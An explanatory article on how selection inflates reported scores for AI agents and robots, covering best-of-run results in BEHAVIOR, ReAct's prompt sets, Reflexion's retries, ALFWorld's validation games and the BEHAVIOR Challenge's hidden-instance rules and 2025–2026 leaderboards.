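Besides the average of their three BEHAVIOR test runs, He and colleagues report the scores they would get by picking the best result for each task, or for each instance, from all their past evaluations. The third row below is calculated from their results for individual tasks.

| Result reported | Full success |
|---|---|
| Average of the three runs | 40.9% |
| Best whole run | 41.6% |
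| Best of the three runs for each task | 49.2% |
| Best past result for each task | 55.2% |
| Best past result for each instance | 79.5% |

Choosing the best of three whole runs adds 0.7 points to the score, while choosing the best run separately for each task adds 8.3. Lucky and unlucky tasks partly cancel out within a whole run, but choosing by task keeps only the lucky results. In "organising school stuff", for example, the robot succeeded in 2, 7 and 3 of ten episodes in the three runs, so choosing by task would keep the 7.

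If *T* tasks are independent and equally variable, the standard deviation of the overall score is 1/√T times that of a single task's score. Choosing the best result for each task therefore inflates the overall score √T times as much as choosing the best whole run, or ten times as much for 100 tasks. In these results, the ratio is about twelve.

The last two rows draw on runs with different settings, so some of the gain could come from settings that suit particular tasks. However, He and colleagues had already used earlier evaluations to choose settings for each task, and the resulting system scored 40.9% in a fresh run. Much of the remaining gap to 55.2% is therefore probably luck. They label these results cherry-picked and call the 79.5% an optimistic upper bound.

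### ReAct's six prompt sets

*ReAct*, which popularised agents that write out their reasoning between actions, reports both a best and an average score for ALFWorld. Its researchers wrote three example episodes for each type of task and put two of them in the prompt, which allows six prompt sets because the two can appear in either order. The agent won 71% of the 134 unseen games with the best set and 48% with the worst, and the average across sets was 57%.

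The paper's abstract reports a 34-point lead over earlier trained agents, which is the gap between ReAct's 71% and the 37% of an agent called BUTLER. BUTLER's score was also a best result, chosen from eight, so the comparison is reasonably fair. ReAct's main finding doesn't depend on the selection, because even its worst prompt set beat both BUTLER's best result and the best result without written reasoning (45%).

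Luck explains only a small part of the 14 points between the best set and the average. Six draws from a normal distribution span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so a range of 48% to 71% suggests a standard deviation of about 9 points. The sampling error on 134 games is about 4 points, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance. By the formula above, the best prompt set would win about 68% of new games of the same kind. Someone who tests six prompt sets and keeps the best should expect a result near that figure, while someone who uses one untested set should expect about 57%.

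### Reflexion's repeated attempts

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) reported that their agent completed 130 of the same 134 games, or 97%. The agent could attempt each game up to 12 times, and a win on any attempt counted as a success. After a failed attempt, it wrote a short note about what had gone wrong and read its notes before trying again.

A 97% success rate within 12 attempts measures whether an agent can eventually solve a game with feedback and retries. An agent that learned nothing between attempts, but had a 25% chance of winning each one, would still win 96.8% of games within 12 independent attempts (1 − 0.75¹²). The 97% therefore can't be compared with another agent's score on first attempts.

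Reflexion's notes did help in the games. Shinn and colleagues also tested an agent that restarted failed games without writing notes. It stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished 22 points behind Reflexion. The comparison is fair because both agents had the same number of attempts. In WebShop, the notes helped so little that the researchers stopped after four attempts.

A score from repeated attempts is legitimate if the paper states the number of attempts and the agent will have similar chances to retry in real use. A programming agent can often run tests, see that they fail and easily try again. In ALFWorld, every new attempt puts the objects back where they started, so an agent that found the bowl in cabinet 4 can go straight there next time. A robot in a real kitchen doesn't get this reset, so it may not be able to retry after a mistake such as dropping the bowl.

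The success signal must also be available when people use the agent. ALFWorld ends a game when the agent wins, and Reflexion used simple signs of failure, such as repeating the same action without effect. If an agent learns from a benchmark's hidden checker that its answer was wrong, it has information an ordinary user couldn't give it.

An agent can also practise repeatedly without inflating its test score, if it practises on instances that aren't in the test. In their 2026 BEHAVIOR entry, Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra practise on training instances, with special tools to save the scene, retry a difficult step and check which goal conditions held. They then froze its notes and conversation, and started each test episode from a fresh copy, without the special tools. When they moved practice sessions to unfamiliar training instances in the last two days, 8 of the 17 first attempts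 succeeded. This success rate is a much better guide to first-attempt performance than results on instances where the agent had already practised.

### ALFWorld's "test" games are a validation set

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train on the first, use the second (the *validation set*) to choose among prompts, settings and saved versions of the model, and test the final choice once on the third (the *test set*). The final choice's validation score tends to be too high because the researchers used that score to choose it.

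Most ALFWorld papers report results on validation games, a name Chen and Chen use for both the seen and the unseen games. Liu and colleagues list the same games as test samples, although they call the two sets "valid-seen" and "valid-unseen" when describing the test. Anyone can download the games and run them as often as they like.

An "unseen" game is one the agent wasn't trained on. The researchers may well have seen results on these games when they chose a prompt or decided when to stop training. If a team compares 20 equally good versions whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, publishing the best score inflates the result by about 3.7 points on average. A reader who sees only the final score can't correct for this.

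The four versions of Liu and colleagues' training method show a milder case. With Qwen3-8B, they scored 90.1%, 91.5%, 92.5% and 92.8% on the unseen games. Choosing the best version after seeing these scores would give a result 1.1 points above the average of the four. Liu and colleagues instead report the 91.5% of their intended version as their main result, and state that another version did better on these games.

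Researchers can avoid the bias in a single paper by holding back some training games, using them to make every choice, and running the unseen games once at the end. But many teams test on the same 134 unseen games, and they are more likely to copy a method that happened to do well on those games. Some selection would therefore remain even if every team held back games this way.

### How the BEHAVIOR Challenge limits selection

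The BEHAVIOR Challenge has stronger protection because its organisers hold some instances that the teams can't run. For the ordinary leaderboard, teams test their own systems on ten public instances of each task and send in the results with videos. The BEHAVIOR Challenge rules for 2026 warn that the simulator can give different results for the same robot on the same instance, and forbid teams to assemble their best outcomes across runs, instances or tasks. The organisers added further rules in BEHAVIOR Challenge updates before the October deadline:

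- Each team submits one run of its final system, with one episode per instance. This rules out the kind of choice that raised He and colleagues' success rate from 40.9% to 79.5%.
- Tasks and instances that a team leaves out count as zero, so a team can't raise its average by submitting only the tasks it does well.
- The team's latest valid submission counts, even if an earlier one scored higher.
- The leaderboard hides all scores in the final week.
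- The organisers run the top entries on hidden instances, and those results replace the public scores in the final ranking.

Hiding the scores has a limited effect because teams run the public test themselves and know their own results. But they can't see how far they trail a rival, which makes it harder to keep resubmitting until a lucky run moves them up.

A team could still break the rules by running the whole public test several times and submitting the best run. The organisers might not notice, but the gain would be small. The Q-score, which gives partial credit for goal conditions, had a standard deviation of 0.008 across the three runs by He and colleagues. The best of five such runs would be about 0.009 above the average.

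Tuning to the public instances is harder to prevent. The rules provide ten more public instances that don't count towards the leaderboard, and a careful team can develop its system on those. In 2025, the BEHAVIOR Challenge also prohibited teams from collecting training data on the evaluation instances. Neither measure stops a team from choosing the settings that raise its public score. The hidden test can reveal the resulting bias, but only for entries the organisers run. They didn't run Larchenko and colleagues' 2026 entry, for example, so its score comes entirely from the team's own test on public instances.

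### Public and hidden scores in 2025

The BEHAVIOR Challenge leaderboard gives both sets of results for the top five teams of 2025. Each set has ten instances of each of 50 tasks, or 500 episodes.

| Team | Public Q-score | Hidden Q-score | Public success | Hidden success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 0.2605 | 0.2599 | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| Comet | 0.1830 | 0.2514 | 14.4% | 11.4% |
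| SimpleAI Robot | 0.1943 | 0.1591 | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| The North Star | 0.1702 | 0.1204 | 12.8% | 7.6% |
| Embodied Intelligence | 0.1110 | 0.0947 | 6.2% | 5.2% |

The winner's Q-score hardly changed, while The North Star, in fourth place, lost 29% of its score. Four of the five success rates fell.

Most of these falls could be due to chance, since four of the five changes are within their margins of error. The exception is the fall of 5.2 points for The North Star, where the margin of error on the difference between the two success rates is about 3.7 points if the episodes are independent. Adjusting for the fact that this is the largest of five changes raises the threshold to about 4.9 points, which the fall still exceeds, so chance remains an unlikely explanation.

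The fall doesn't show that the team cherry-picked its public results. The team might have tuned its system to the public instances without breaking any rule. The organisers' computers or software version might have affected its robot, or the hidden instances might have been harder for its method. The hidden instances were probably not much harder in general, because the winner's success rate rose slightly.

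The five entries' scores will probably drop somewhat on the hidden test, even if every team reports honestly. The organisers chose the entries by public score, which favoured those with lucky public runs, and that luck wouldn't carry over.

Comet's Q-score was 0.068 higher on the hidden instances than in its public result. He and colleagues report that the public evaluation was incomplete when the team submitted it, which helps explain the increase. Comet's average credit on failed episodes rose from about 0.05 to 0.16, while its success rate fell. This suggests that the public result was missing much of the partial credit, so the higher Q-score is poor evidence that the robot did better on the hidden instances.

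The winning team also made choices based on its public-style validation results. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) sorted tasks into three groups by success and trained further on each group separately. Their public and hidden scores were nearly identical, which suggests that these broad choices caused little overfitting.

### The 2026 ranking

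He and colleagues list the top six from the official leaderboard, with their results on the hidden instances.

| Place | Team | Hidden Q-score | Hidden success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2 | IF1001 (He and colleagues) | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 3 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 4 | Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 5 | Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 6 | XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The North Star has the same name as the Huawei team whose score fell so much in 2025. It placed first on hidden instances, so tuning to the public instances can't explain its ranking.

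First place leads second by a large margin, 0.068, but fourth and fifth place differ by only 0.003. If the other systems' scores vary between runs as much as those of He and colleagues' system, the difference between two hidden-test scores has a standard deviation of about 0.008 from that variation alone, so repeating the test could easily reverse fourth and fifth place.

The report by He and colleagues gives a public score only for their own 2026 system, which did about as well on public instances as on hidden ones. This suggests that tuning introduced little bias. However, the public score is for a simplified version that performs slightly worse than the one they submitted, so the submitted version might have scored a little higher on public instances than on hidden ones.

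### What hidden instances can't test

The hidden instances are new arrangements of known tasks. In 2025, only the positions of task-relevant objects and the robot's starting position changed, while the furniture stayed in place and the objects were the same. The 2026 rules likewise describe instances that differ in the initial states of objects and the robot's starting position.

A robot that has learned the route to a particular fridge can therefore reuse that route in the hidden test. According to Larchenko and colleagues, the 2025 test had no unfamiliar types of object or new tasks, and it didn't check whether the robot understood a goal in words. Their winning system took advantage of this by using learned task codes instead of written instructions. Their 2026 entry also used task codes instead of written instructions.

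The system built by He and colleagues is also specialised. They divided the 100 tasks into 17 groups, putting tasks that start in the same room in different groups, and trained an additional set of weights for each group. This helps the robot avoid confusing tasks that begin with nearly the same view. The method is sensible for the challenge, but the system has no group for a task it has never seen.

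Hidden instances also stop protecting against tuning once they become public. The BEHAVIOR-1K page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, now lists a dataset called "2025-challenge-hidden-instances". Researchers can use it to repeat the 2025 test, but they can also tune their agents to it, so new scores on those instances will need the same caution as scores on other public instances.

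Testing whether a robot can do unfamiliar chores would require hidden tasks. The organisers could draw some from the 900 BEHAVIOR-1K activities outside the 2026 challenge. Robots would then have to work from a description of the goal, and systems that rely on a learned code for each task couldn't take part without major changes.
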